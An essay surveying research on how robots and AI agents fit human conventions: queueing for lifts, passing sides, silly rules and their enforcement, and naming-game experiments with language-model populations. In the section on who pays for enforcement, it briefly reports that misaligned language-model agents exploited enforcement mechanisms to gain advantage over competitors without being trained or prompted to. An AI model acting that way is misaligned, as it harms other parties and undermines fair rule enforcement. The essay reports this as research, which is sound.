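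Before the video, some participants read that the robot would give priority to people. Others read that it would not always do so and that its makers had programmed it to be dominant. In the main trial the robot asked either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" It always added that it had to deliver food before it got cold. The shares of participants who chose to let it go first were:

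| What participants had read | No request | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gives way to people | 34–38% | 62–68% | 50–56% |
| The robot may insist on going first | 40–48% | 83% | 65% |

The ranges cover separate groups of participants. Asking clearly helped, but the difference between a polite request and a command was not statistically significant in any of the three direct comparisons. Politeness made people like the robot more.

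Some of the benefit may have come from the reason the robot gave. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which 60 per cent of people let a stranger use a photocopier ahead of them when the stranger gave no reason, and 94 per cent did when the stranger claimed to be in a rush. Saying "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, worked almost as well, at 93 per cent. Since the robot gave its reason with both requests, the lift study cannot separate the effect of asking from the effect of explaining.

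Babel and colleagues attribute the high figure of 83 per cent to status. Most participants saw the robot as a machine, an assistant or a tool, and they suggest that people might need to start seeing service robots as equals. The payoff table offers a simpler explanation, because anyone who thinks the robot is more than 50 per cent likely to go should wait, whatever they think of its status. Participants who had read about the dominant robot put that probability at 75 per cent on average, and the others at 30 per cent.

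But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the trials without a request, participants who had read about the dominant robot put the probability at 67 per cent, yet fewer than half of them waited. They may not have expected a clash in a video to affect them, or they may have felt entitled to go first because they had called the lift.

People also accepted the robot less when it went first than when it waited. Those who had chosen to go first and then saw the robot take the lift liked it least. More participants were willing to wait when they imagined a human courier behaving in the same way. After a polite request, for example, 86 per cent would wait for the courier, compared with 68 per cent for the robot. This comparison may overstate the difference, because participants only imagined the courier but saw the robot on film.

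### Whose place the robot holds

Babel and colleagues also ask whether robots might deserve some priority because they do people's jobs or "act as proxies for people". Suppose a robot is bringing Dana the lunch she ordered to the tenth floor. If the robot holds Dana's place in the queue for the lift, Ben, who arrives after it, waits no longer than he would if Dana had come down to fetch the food herself. Anyone who pushes past the robot wrongs Dana, who isn't there to object. If the robot has no place in the queue, it should wait until no people are left, which could take an hour at noon in a busy building.

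Even people have not always agreed on whether someone can keep a place in a queue while away from it. Krawczyk and colleagues summarise interviews that the psychologist Leon Mann's team conducted in 1967 among some 10,000 people queuing for tickets at a Melbourne stadium. Some groups took turns queuing, with one person holding up to four places. Depending on how far forward they stood, between 23 and 39 per cent of those interviewed belonged to such a group, and between 24 and 35 per cent considered place-keeping permissible.

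Robots make it harder to decide who should go first because sending them takes almost none of their owners' time. People who queue for themselves can hold only one place at a time. Suppose a restaurant sends five robots to the same lift, each trip takes a minute, and Ana arrives just behind them. She waits five minutes, but would have waited only one if the restaurant had sent one courier with five bags. Giving each robot its own place therefore favours whoever has the most robots. A limit of one place per owner would be fairer to Ana, but she can't see which robots have the same owner.

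It seems reasonable to let a robot hold the place of the person it serves if it takes up no more of the lift's time than that person would. A building could approximate this by letting each delivery company send one robot at a time through the ordinary queue. Neither lift study tested what bystanders think of such rules.

A robot that doesn't object when people push in ahead of it could also make the people behind it less likely to object. In Milgram's queues, a single assistant who did not react to an intruder cut the share of objections from the next person from 36 to 17 per cent. The space in front of a robot might therefore become the easiest place to jump the queue, though the person behind the robot would lose as much time as if the intruder had pushed in directly in front of them.

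### When a stop does not mean "after you"

A robot that is going to give way still has to make this clear. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two kinds of cleaning robot at work in a large European airport. They picked out 40 episodes from six hours of video for close study, many because something had gone wrong. The study therefore shows how misunderstandings unfold, but not how common they are.

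In one episode, a couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall when a robot stopped directly in their path. It would probably have cleared their path in time if it had kept going. Both groups stopped too. After a few seconds, the people started to walk round it, one group on each side. Almost at once the robot set off again, into the path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull her child along to get past before it reached them.

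In the payoff table's terms, everyone first waited and then everyone went. The people seem to have taken the robot's stop as permission to go, but the robot was not giving way to them. A robot may stop because it has found no safe route, which is the freezing robot problem, or because of a fault, and from outside both look the same as giving way.

Brown and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a lack of mutual adjustment. When one pedestrian turns aside, the other normally takes this as a cue and moves a little the other way. The robot instead turned towards the mother and child as they went round it. The researchers suggest that a robot waiting for a lift should position itself so that people can see it is waiting, instead of just stopping nearby.

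A simple remedy would be for a robot that has stopped for somebody to wait until they have passed, even if its route clears earlier. At the airport, this would have delayed the robot by a few seconds. It would also make stopping a more reliable signal, because people could learn that a stationary robot won't start moving just as they do. It would not help if the robot had stopped for another reason and was blocking a doorway, where people need it to move.

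### Finding a queue and its end

In another episode, three people were queuing at an airport cafe when a cleaning robot drove towards the gap between the first and the second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back to let it through. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side, and the second person made more room. The robot's steering wheel spun all the way to the right and then to the left. It then turned away and went round the end of the queue, where the third person had to step aside.

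The robot treated the space between two customers in the coffee queue as free floor, but it took nobody's turn because it was not there to collect an order. The people in the queue seemed to understand this, since they made room for it and looked more amused than annoyed. If a delivery robot had driven into the same gap to collect an order, it would have been pushing in.

To avoid both mistakes, a robot needs to recognise that these people form a queue and know where it ends. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, turned this into a problem that an ordinary route planner can solve. The method has four steps:

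1. The robot marks its goal and the people around it on a map 24 metres square, with cells of 20 centimetres.
2. A neural network looks for a line of people leading to the goal and draws an imaginary U-shaped wall around it, open only at the back.
3. The planner adds this wall to the real obstacles and finds the shortest route to the goal. That route now runs to the end of the queue.
4. The robot stops behind the last person and moves up whenever that person does.

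The researchers trained the network on 500,000 computer-generated maps, with two to five people in each queue. In tests with queues of up to 15 people, the network produced a route that joined the queue correctly on 95.75 per cent of 400 maps. It also learned to send the robot round groups in conversation instead of between them. But the generated queues were nearly straight, with people at most half a metre to either side of the line and no more than 1.5 metres apart. Real queues often bend round furniture, and Krawczyk and colleagues cite research showing that the shape of a room can make it unclear where a newcomer should stand.

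*Where Should I Join?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent system that handles less regular queues and does not need to know the goal in advance. It was developed for uses such as robotic guide dogs and mobility scooters. The user gives an instruction such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall", and the robot has to work out which people are in that queue and where to stand.

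The program first splits everyone in view into smaller and smaller clusters by how close together they are. It tries several dividing lines at each split, since people in a queue often leave uneven gaps. A model trained on images and text then scores how well each cluster matches the instruction. Once the program has chosen a cluster, a second network takes its members' positions and the directions they face, and estimates how suitable each free spot on the floor is for joining them.

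The researchers tested it on 42 real scenes containing queues, conversations or audiences. In a queue, the robot's chosen spot counted as valid if it was 0.5 to 1.2 metres from the last person and the robot faced within 30 degrees of the queue's direction. Across all the scenes, the system chose a valid spot and direction 90 per cent of the time and took about a second. GPT-5.5, given worked examples, did so 60 per cent of the time and took 49 seconds. Newer general-purpose models might choose better, but speed also matters because a queue can easily grow in 49 seconds.

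When the researchers told the system which people belonged to the group, its success rate rose to 95 per cent. Mistakes about membership matter most in queues, because a robot that overlooks the last person takes that person's place. In one scene the system failed because a customer stood at twice the usual distance from the others. A person who is unsure can ask "Are you in the queue?", and a robot could do the same.

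Fang and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot. It joined a stationary queue correctly in four out of five trials, and also in four out of five when another person joined the queue while it was approaching. In the second case, the robot chose a new place behind the newcomer only after seeing the larger group in three camera frames in a row, which kept it from changing course whenever somebody walked past. Five trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but a changing queue is a more realistic test than a photograph.

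Both systems infer the order of a queue from where people stand. This would not work in front of many lifts, where people wait scattered and remember who came before them. A robot there could treat everyone present when it arrives as ahead of it and everyone who comes later as behind it, without knowing the order among the others. It would have to keep track of people as they moved, and if it lost track of someone, it could let that person go first.

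### Cars at a four-way stop

At a junction with stop signs on all four approaches, American drivers also go in order of arrival. If two cars on neighbouring approaches stop at the same time, the one on the left gives way to the one on the right. But if four cars stop together, each has another on its right, so under this rule they would all wait, and one driver has to start anyway.

A collision between cars is much worse than two people blocking a lift, so a careful driver is reluctant to start. Suppose a collision loses the driver 100 points instead of 2, and the other driver will go with probability *g*. Going then scores 3(1 − *g*) − 100*g* on average, while waiting scores *g*. Going is better only if *g* is below about 3 per cent, so a driverless car that used these scores would need to be about 97 per cent sure that the other driver would wait.

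A self-driving car that took any movement as a sign that a driver was about to go would rarely be sure that the others were waiting, because people tend to roll forward while they wait. If each of three other cars is completely still half the time, independently of the others, all three are still at once only an eighth of the time. A car that waited for such a moment could repeatedly miss its turn. Other drivers would also learn to take advantage of it, since going earns 3 points against a car that always waits, and waiting earns nothing.

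A more assertive car can roll forward slowly when its turn comes. This signals to other drivers that it is about to go, while it can still stop if one of them goes anyway. If they hold back, *g* falls and the car can continue. The same movement works out of turn, because a driver who sees a car already pulling out does best to let it go. A car that always did this out of turn would gain time by pushing in, but two such cars meeting would collide or both have to brake.

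Starting and then hesitating can be worse than waiting or going. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier study of videos on social media, in which driverless cars stopped as if to give way and then moved off just as the other driver did. Both stopped again, and it was unclear who should go. People are more likely to post a video of a stand-off than of an uneventful junction, so the study can't show how often this happens.

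Average delay is a poor measure of whether a driverless car has the right balance between caution and assertiveness, because a car can reduce its delay by taking other people's turns. It would be better to record who stopped first at each junction, then count how often the driverless car went first after stopping first and how often it went first after stopping second. An overcautious car would score low on the first count, and a pushy one would score high on the second.

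## Pointless rules and what they reveal about enforcement

Keeping right and queueing in order help other people directly. People also enforce many rules that don't, such as dress codes. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if one person's compliance brings nobody else a direct material benefit, and important if it does. People may still care deeply about a silly rule.

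One example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. A robot that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly well would break the same rules he does.

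"Keep right" is arbitrary but not silly, because anyone who breaks it gets in somebody's way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can be useful even if they don't help people coordinate, because they show newcomers whether a group enforces its rules at all.

### What a newcomer can learn from a trivial rule

Suppose Ana moves into an apartment building where residents must not take each other's parcels from the lobby or step on a crest in the lobby floor. Both rules depend on neighbours objecting when they see someone break them. Ana knows the rules but not how many neighbours would object. She seldom has a parcel in the lobby, but people walk past the crest all day. If the same neighbours enforce both rules, she can judge how safe her parcels are by watching how those neighbours behave near the crest.

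In the model, members of a group meet in random pairs, and a rule drawn at random applies to each meeting. One member is the possible victim of a breach and the other is a bystander. An outsider then decides whether to break the rule. Some members, the punishers, would punish any breach, and the rest never punish. Punishers give up a small number of points, *c*, in every meeting to show that they would punish a breach, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points, whatever the outsider does. Members can leave the group before any meeting and get 0 points from then on.

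Ignoring the cost *c*, Ana gains by staying only if more than half of the others are punishers. Her belief consists of two numbers, α and β, as if she had already met α punishers and β non-punishers. She estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β), and adds 1 to α after meeting a punisher or to β after meeting a non-punisher.

Suppose she starts with α at 1.2 and β at 0.8, so her estimate is 0.6, which happens to be correct. If the first person she meets is a non-punisher, which happens 40 per cent of the time, her estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and staying looks like a mistake. Now suppose there are nine meetings about the crest for every one about parcels. After ten meetings, only one of which put a parcel at stake, her estimate is below 0.5 only if she has met four punishers or fewer. The probability of that is 17 per cent.

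Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members with different proportions of silly rules:

| Punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate | Effect of having more silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | High | Groups shrank and collapsed more often as *c* rose |
| 60% | Low | Groups survived better if *c* was low |
| 40% | Low | Groups collapsed sooner if *c* was low |

In the second case, about 75 per cent of the groups in which nine in ten meetings were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Each time step was long enough for about one important meeting per member. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even when they survived. In the third case, an early collapse benefits the members, because on average they lose points by staying in a group that does not protect them.

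The first case shows how much members lose to silly rules when they have little left to learn. With *c* at 0.02, a punisher loses 0.2 over ten meetings. If only one of the ten is important, she gains 0.1 from it on average, because she is the victim half the time and gains an average of 0.2 when she is. With *c* at 0.0005, she loses only 0.005 over the ten meetings.

The benefit depends on the assumption that a punisher punishes every kind of breach. If Ana's neighbours scolded people for stepping on the crest but ignored theft, watching them would mislead her. The model also adds meetings governed by silly rules without taking time from important ones, so it may understate the burden of silly rules.

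### Foragers with a needless taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a different benefit. They trained populations of 12 agents, eight at a time, to forage in a small simulated world with 24 colours of berry. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous and reduces the value of every further berry to 1 point, but only after a delay of 100 time steps. By then an agent has usually eaten many other berries and cannot easily tell which one poisoned it.

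Agents can also fire a beam that costs the user 20 points and the target 35. Eating a taboo berry makes an agent change colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever hits it then gains 15 points instead of losing 20. The researchers compared three conditions:

- No berry is taboo.
- The poisonous berry is taboo.
- The poisonous berry and one harmless berry are taboo.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo, they first learned to stop hitting agents who had broken no rule, then to hit agents who had broken one, and finally to avoid the taboo berry. Agents with two taboos learned these steps faster and spent less time poisoned. Later in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many colours were forbidden.

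Köster and colleagues measured the benefit to the group by comparing the total points of 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two in each of ten training periods. Populations with two taboos scored higher in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for testing ten periods. The test statistics imply gaps of about 1.4 and 1.2 times the typical spread among populations in the same condition. These effects were large but temporary. Each successful punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points, the value of five berries, so a needless taboo has to prevent a good deal of poisoning to benefit the group overall.

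Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, and a second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on. When the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object, those trained with two taboos were quicker to hit an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting innocent agents, while none with two did. Its experiments also varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The second taboo tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently. Among groups of six to ten players, it helped most with eight,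 the number in the main experiment, so the benefit found there may be larger than is typical.

The explanation does not require the extra rule to be pointless. A second poisonous berry with its own taboo might have given agents just as much practice and prevented more harm, but the main experiment did not test this. The researchers also supplied both the taboos and the 15-point reward for enforcing them, so the study cannot explain why anyone would start punishing. They say their result does not show why silly rules evolved in human societies.

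People may also learn in the opposite order from the foragers. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that children's early enforcement builds on their early compliance. Adults who move into a building already know how to object, so extra practice would help them less than it helps an agent that starts from nothing.

Joel Leibo and Raphael Köster, who both worked on the study, have since helped write *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a broader critique of models built on rewards. It points out that small changes in the order of the chosen payoffs can greatly change the results, and that researchers have little to guide them in choosing. It proposes that people mostly act by completing patterns learned from their culture. The reward for hitting offenders in the berry game is one such choice of payoff. If agents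 had lost points for punishing an offender, as they did where nothing was taboo, they would have had no reason to learn to do it.

### The argument applied to machines

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by asking what would happen if many machines that ignore silly rules joined a human group. An argument that this would do harm needs five premises:

1. People are unsure whether others will enforce the rules that matter, and this affects what they do.
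2. They judge it partly by how others react to breaches of trivial rules.
3. Machines take the place of some of the people who would have reacted.
4. Machines that treat a rule as pointless neither keep it nor react when others break it.
5. No other source of evidence makes up for the loss.

If all five hold, people will have less evidence about whether their neighbours keep and enforce the rules that matter. Some may then give up on a group that works, and others may stay too long in one that doesn't.

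Outside the simulations, *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports the idea that people watch how others punish. It argues that they do this to judge whether their social order is still stable, and concludes that AI agents should join in enforcement, for example by refusing to do business with firms that flout the law. However, its examples mostly concern rules with obvious consequences, so they do not show that silly rules are needed.

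The 2026 human study *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* comes closer to testing the second premise. It examined whether people who see others punish some violations learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new ones. As the title indicates, people do adjust how they punish based on what they observe. But this doesn't show whether Ana would trust her neighbours with a parcel after watching them protect a crest.

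Machines among the bystanders can make Ana much more likely to misjudge the building. Suppose five of the ten bystanders she meets are delivery robots that never react to anyone who steps on the crest. If she disregards them, she has only five useful observations, and the chance that she wrongly gives up on the building rises from 17 to 32 per cent. If she counts them as neighbours who do not care, the chance is 92 per cent, even if the robots would report every theft. The robots' inaction could also make people react less, since people in Milgram's queues were less likely to object when other bystanders did nothing.

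This calculation concerns robots as bystanders. Ana learns about her neighbours from how they respond to a breach, so she learns little from a robot that steers round the crest. If the robot drives over the crest and somebody complains to its operator, she gains some evidence that her neighbours enforce the rule. If nobody complains, she cannot tell whether they have stopped caring or exempt robots. The case for enforcing silly rules is therefore more direct than the case for obeying them, although obeying avoids this confusion and usually takes a robot little effort.

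*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that silly rules, which have no material consequences, may also signal that a person belongs to a group and is generally willing to follow its norms. If residents walk round the crest to show that they belong, they may conclude nothing when a robot drives over it, because nobody thought the robot was a resident.

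The fifth premise seems the weakest. A building could publish how many parcels went missing and what happened to the thieves, and Ana would learn more from that than from any number of encounters at the crest. Robots could carry a notice listing the breaches they report. A small, informal group without records would have more trouble replacing what its members learn by watching each other.

### Finding out which pointless rules exist

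A robot cannot work out a silly rule from its purpose, so it has to learn the rule from what people do and what they object to. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. It used 50 invented, arbitrary rules for simulated cafes, shops and similar places, such as which door to leave by or what zigzag shape a queue should take. A newcomer spent 200 steps among agents who already followed the rule. Anyone who broke it got a red cross that everybody could see.

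The best model, Claude Opus 5, then completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 per cent, but in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The models learned most from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but revised this conclusion only after it was penalised itself.

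These models therefore make little use of the kind of evidence silly rules are supposed to supply. Ana can learn about the crest by watching her neighbours, but a robot with the same weakness might learn about it only after driving over it until people complained. Newer models may be better at this. Training a small model on some of the rules raised its score on related new rules from 0 to 13.7 per cent at best, but did not make it learn noticeably more from watching others.

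*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mistake. A newcomer had to discover a hidden rule of writing, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", before the other agents would share their answers. Some of those agents also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, and newcomers often copied these along with the rule. They did so even when answers were limited to 200 words and the quirks included opening with a sonnet. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

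The two studies do not fully agree. When Li and colleagues gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule, though they tested this only on eight rules it had already mastered. Wynn and colleagues used different models and had them edit a small model's answers, so the problem may not affect every system. Where it does, robots could turn one resident's habit of using the left-hand door into what looks like a building rule.

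A robot also needs to know which rules are silly so that, when it cannot keep them all, it can break the silly ones first, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend. If the only way round the crest is blocked and someone upstairs urgently needs medicine, the robot should drive over the crest. They also expect silly rules to vary between places for no particular reason, so a robot should be slower to assume that a dress code applies elsewhere than that a speed limit does.

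### Who pays for enforcement

Machines could make enforcement easier by recording every footstep on the crest. But if robots enforced the rule perfectly, Ana would learn nothing about her neighbours, since people would obey whether or not any neighbour cared. Enforcement also gives agents a new way to harm each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, even when nobody had trained or prompted them to. Better-designed mechanisms resisted this. Mistakes are harmful too. In the berry game, the group loses 55 points when an agent hits an innocent agent, compared with 20 when it hits an offender.

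The most serious omission in the silly-rules model is the burden of obeying. The model treats the people who obey or break the rules as outsiders to the group, so it does not count what they give up. One of the paper's examples of a silly rule is a dress code that requires a head covering in public, which can be a heavy burden on the people it applies to, even if enforcing it takes others little effort. A rule that bars cleaners from the front lift would likewise burden the cleaners while giving residents frequent evidence of enforcement.

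The argument does not justify rules like these, because a harmless rule about a crest would provide the same evidence. But a robot that learned to enforce whatever it saw people enforce would help keep such rules going. It could also revive rules that people have dropped. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots trained on texts such as old children's stories may perpetuate outdated norms.

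A group that drops a demeaning rule could briefly look as if it had stopped enforcing its rules in general. If the residents stop objecting when cleaners use the front lift, Ana may conclude that they no longer care about parcels either. They can avoid this by announcing the change, so that she knows cleaners are now allowed to use it. The Knight Institute essay says laws work this way. A legislature can require seat belts from one day to the next, and people do not take the change as a sign that the old laws have lapsed.

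## Machines as members of the population

A single robot that keeps left where people keep right gets in the way but does not change the custom. If many robots keep left, people may start to do the same. Researchers have mostly studied how a minority changes a convention through an experiment called the naming game, which uses words instead of movement.

In each round, two members of a group meet at random and each proposes a name for the same thing. They are rewarded if the names match and penalized if they don't, then go on to other partners. As with the sides of the corridor, no name is better than another, and there is no reward for agreement across the whole group.

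### How a quarter of a group can change the rule

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Paired participants each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they did not. They saw only their own choice and their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name.

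The researchers then added people who always gave the same new name, whatever anyone else did. The critical mass is the share of the group that such a committed minority must reach before the rest follow. In the five groups where the minority made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25 to 31 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent were. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group. In one pair of groups, the new name caught on only in the group whose minority had one more person.

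A quarter of a group can prevail because people judge what is usual from a small sample. Suppose again that walkers in the corridor copy the majority of the last five people they met, except for a committed 20 per cent who always keep left. Everyone else keeps right at first. The chance that at least three of an uncommitted walker's last five kept left is about 6 per cent, so about 6 per cent of uncommitted walkers switch. That raises the total on the left to 25 per cent, so more walkers meet a majority who keep left, and the next rounds take the total to 28 and 31 per cent. It keeps rising until everyone keeps left. If the committed share is 15 per cent, the total stops rising just under 20 per cent.

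The critical mass in this example is about 17 per cent. If walkers remember 11 people instead of five, it rises to 24 per cent. That agrees well with the experiment, where a memory of 9 to 13 past partners fitted the players' choices best. Young's chance flips happen only when several people make the same mistake close together, whereas a committed minority makes that choice at every meeting.

Centola and colleagues do not expect the critical mass to be 25 per cent everywhere. Their players had used the old name only briefly and had no attachment to it. In the researchers' model, a moderate preference for the old convention raised the critical mass only slightly, but they did not test this on people.

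### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the people with 24 copies of one language model. Each copy received a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its last five meetings. A copy earned 100 points if it chose the same letter as its partner and lost 50 if it didn't. The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a group.

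Groups running three of the four models tested agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, while those running Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed. Different runs ended on different letters, as the multiple-equilibria test requires, but groups settled on some letters much more often than others.

This preference could appear even when single agents had none. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 51 per cent of the time at their first meeting, which is consistent with chance, so testing one agent at that point would not have revealed the preference. By their third meeting, they chose M 56 per cent of the time because of how they responded to mismatches. Agents that had played M and then Q, and mismatched both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had played Q and then M, and also mismatched both times,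 went back to Q in only 45 per cent.

The critical mass also varied far more than it seems to among people. In groups running Llama 3, a committed minority of 2 per cent was enough to overturn the weaker letter, while overturning one of the conventions among Llama 2 agents took 67 per cent. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

### Whether the models were recalling the game

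Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such experiments may simply have been in the models' training data. They gave 14 models the instructions and asked what the setup resembled. Most of the answers identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many also predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation's code made agreement trivial, because after a match it cut an agent's list of names down to the one that had worked.

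In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this cut is a standard part of the naming game, and that agreement within a pair does not explain agreement across a group. Different pairs succeed with different names at first, so the group would stay divided if every agent kept repeating its first success, which is the strategy the models gave when asked. The models also responded as if they had only one partner. Finally, committed minorities overturned established names, whereas agents reciting the known result should have kept them.

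The reply is convincing about which name wins, since an agent could not have learned from a published experiment to prefer M to Q. It is less convincing about how much of the agreement comes from interaction. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with 12 smaller models that anyone can download. In five of them, all of the first 20 meetings that he could examine were already matches, always on the first name in the list, which every agent had seen in the same order.

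When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models still settled on the same name as before, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree instead of 50, the fewest his test could detect. So the agents negotiated a little, but they mostly agreed because they arrived with the same preference, much as two strangers might both choose Grand Central Station as a meeting place.

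The tipping results did not match human ones either. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven models, and none of the estimates fell between 21 and 25 per cent. Two models tipped at 20 per cent and five needed at least 30. A critical mass measured among people is therefore a poor guide to the critical mass in a group of software agents, and the reverse is probably also true.

### Larger groups, networks and mixed models

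Chance matters less as a group grows. Suppose each walker starts on the right with probability 51 per cent. Most walkers then start on the right 53 per cent of the time in a group of 11, 58 per cent in a group of 101, and 98 per cent in a group of 10,001. If the initial majority wins, a slight shared preference nearly always decides the outcome in a large group but has little effect in a small one.

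Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then ran large simulations from those records instead of querying the models each time. Above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size was two agents for one model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another.

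Groups did not always settle on the word that single agents preferred. Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" at their first meeting, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The result also depended on the model. With "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and the other two on "his", although single agents differed little. In a small trial, it may therefore seem that either word could become the convention, when a large deployment would always settle on the same one.

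In all these groups, any member could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same records but let each agent meet only certain others. When every agent had only four fixed partners, agreement took up to 12 times as long. In two of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the network changed which word the agents usually agreed on.

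Position mattered most for committed minorities. On a network where a few agents had many partners and most had few, the median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions. In a building, a robot in the main lobby meets far more people than one in a back corridor.

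Real groups of agents also mix models. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues put a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in one group, with eight agents of each. Each model's agents started with memories full of that model's own meaningless label. In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, there was no clear winner.

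According to the researchers, the stronger models won because each one sticks more consistently to whatever label is most common in its memory, so other agents' labels change its behaviour less. Accuracy gave them no advantage, because no label was correct. This explanation suggests that in mixed groups, including groups of people and robots, whoever adjusts least has the most influence on the convention.

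### What word games leave out

None of these experiments involved bodies moving through a space. Players of a naming game choose at the same moment, but Ana can see a robot coming and step aside. If she can easily avoid a left-keeping robot every time, she has less reason to change how she passes people.

Ana can also tell the robot from a person. In the human experiment, the committed players looked like everyone else, so the other players took their choices as evidence about the whole group. Ana could instead learn to pass robots on the left and people on the right. This rule is harder to remember than a single rule for everyone, but it is stable, and robots could then become very numerous without changing how people pass each other.

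People also bring habits from elsewhere. Anyone who works in the building also walks on streets where others keep right, and those encounters reinforce the old custom. The players who named faces had no such outside experience.

The Michigan hallway study and Johnson and Kuipers' wheelchair trial both suggest that a robot can lead people to one side, but neither shows that those people then behaved differently with each other. The word games make it plausible that robots could shift a custom about which side to pass on, but they don't show how many robots it would take.

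### Robots that all change at once

If people learn from whoever they meet, the robots' share of meetings probably matters more than their share of the population. Suppose 200 people each make 10 trips a day through a building, while 20 robots each make 100. The robots are 9 per cent of the population but make half of the trips.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) supports this only loosely. It simulates agents on a grid or network who copy the majority of their neighbours. A committed minority that stayed still needed to be about 25 per cent of the population to change the convention. If its members occasionally swapped places with a neighbour, they needed only about a tenth of that. However, the other agents never moved on their own, so the minority had an advantage that robots would lack among people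 who also move around.

Robots that share a policy also change together. Suppose each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of switching sides each day. About 10 will switch on a given day, and practically never more than 30. Now suppose 1,000 robots run the same software, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that an update switches their side. The average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 switch together on about one day in 100, and none switch on the other days. A single update could therefore create a committed minority overnight, even against a custom that would survive centuries of separate human mistakes.

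The change can be unintentional. In one of Bin Tareaf's tests, groups running one model formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when an agent's short description of itself was a sentence, but never when it was a table. A navigation update meant to save battery power could likewise bias robots slightly toward a different side of every corridor.

The outcome depends on how often people meet the robots. Suppose that the walkers who copy the majority of the last five they met count robots the same as people. If robots that now keep left account for 20 per cent of meetings, everyone ends up on the left. If they account for 15 per cent, the custom of keeping right survives, but at any time about 6 per cent of people keep left because they have recently met several robots. About 11 per cent of meetings between two people would then end in a block.

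A fleet of robots can also make a custom harder to change. If robots account for 20 per cent of meetings and always keep right, people who want to move everyone to the left would have to make up 27 per cent of the human walkers, compared with 17 per cent without the robots. This is useful if the custom works well, but if a new doorway makes the left safer, the robots would keep people on the worse side until somebody changed the software.

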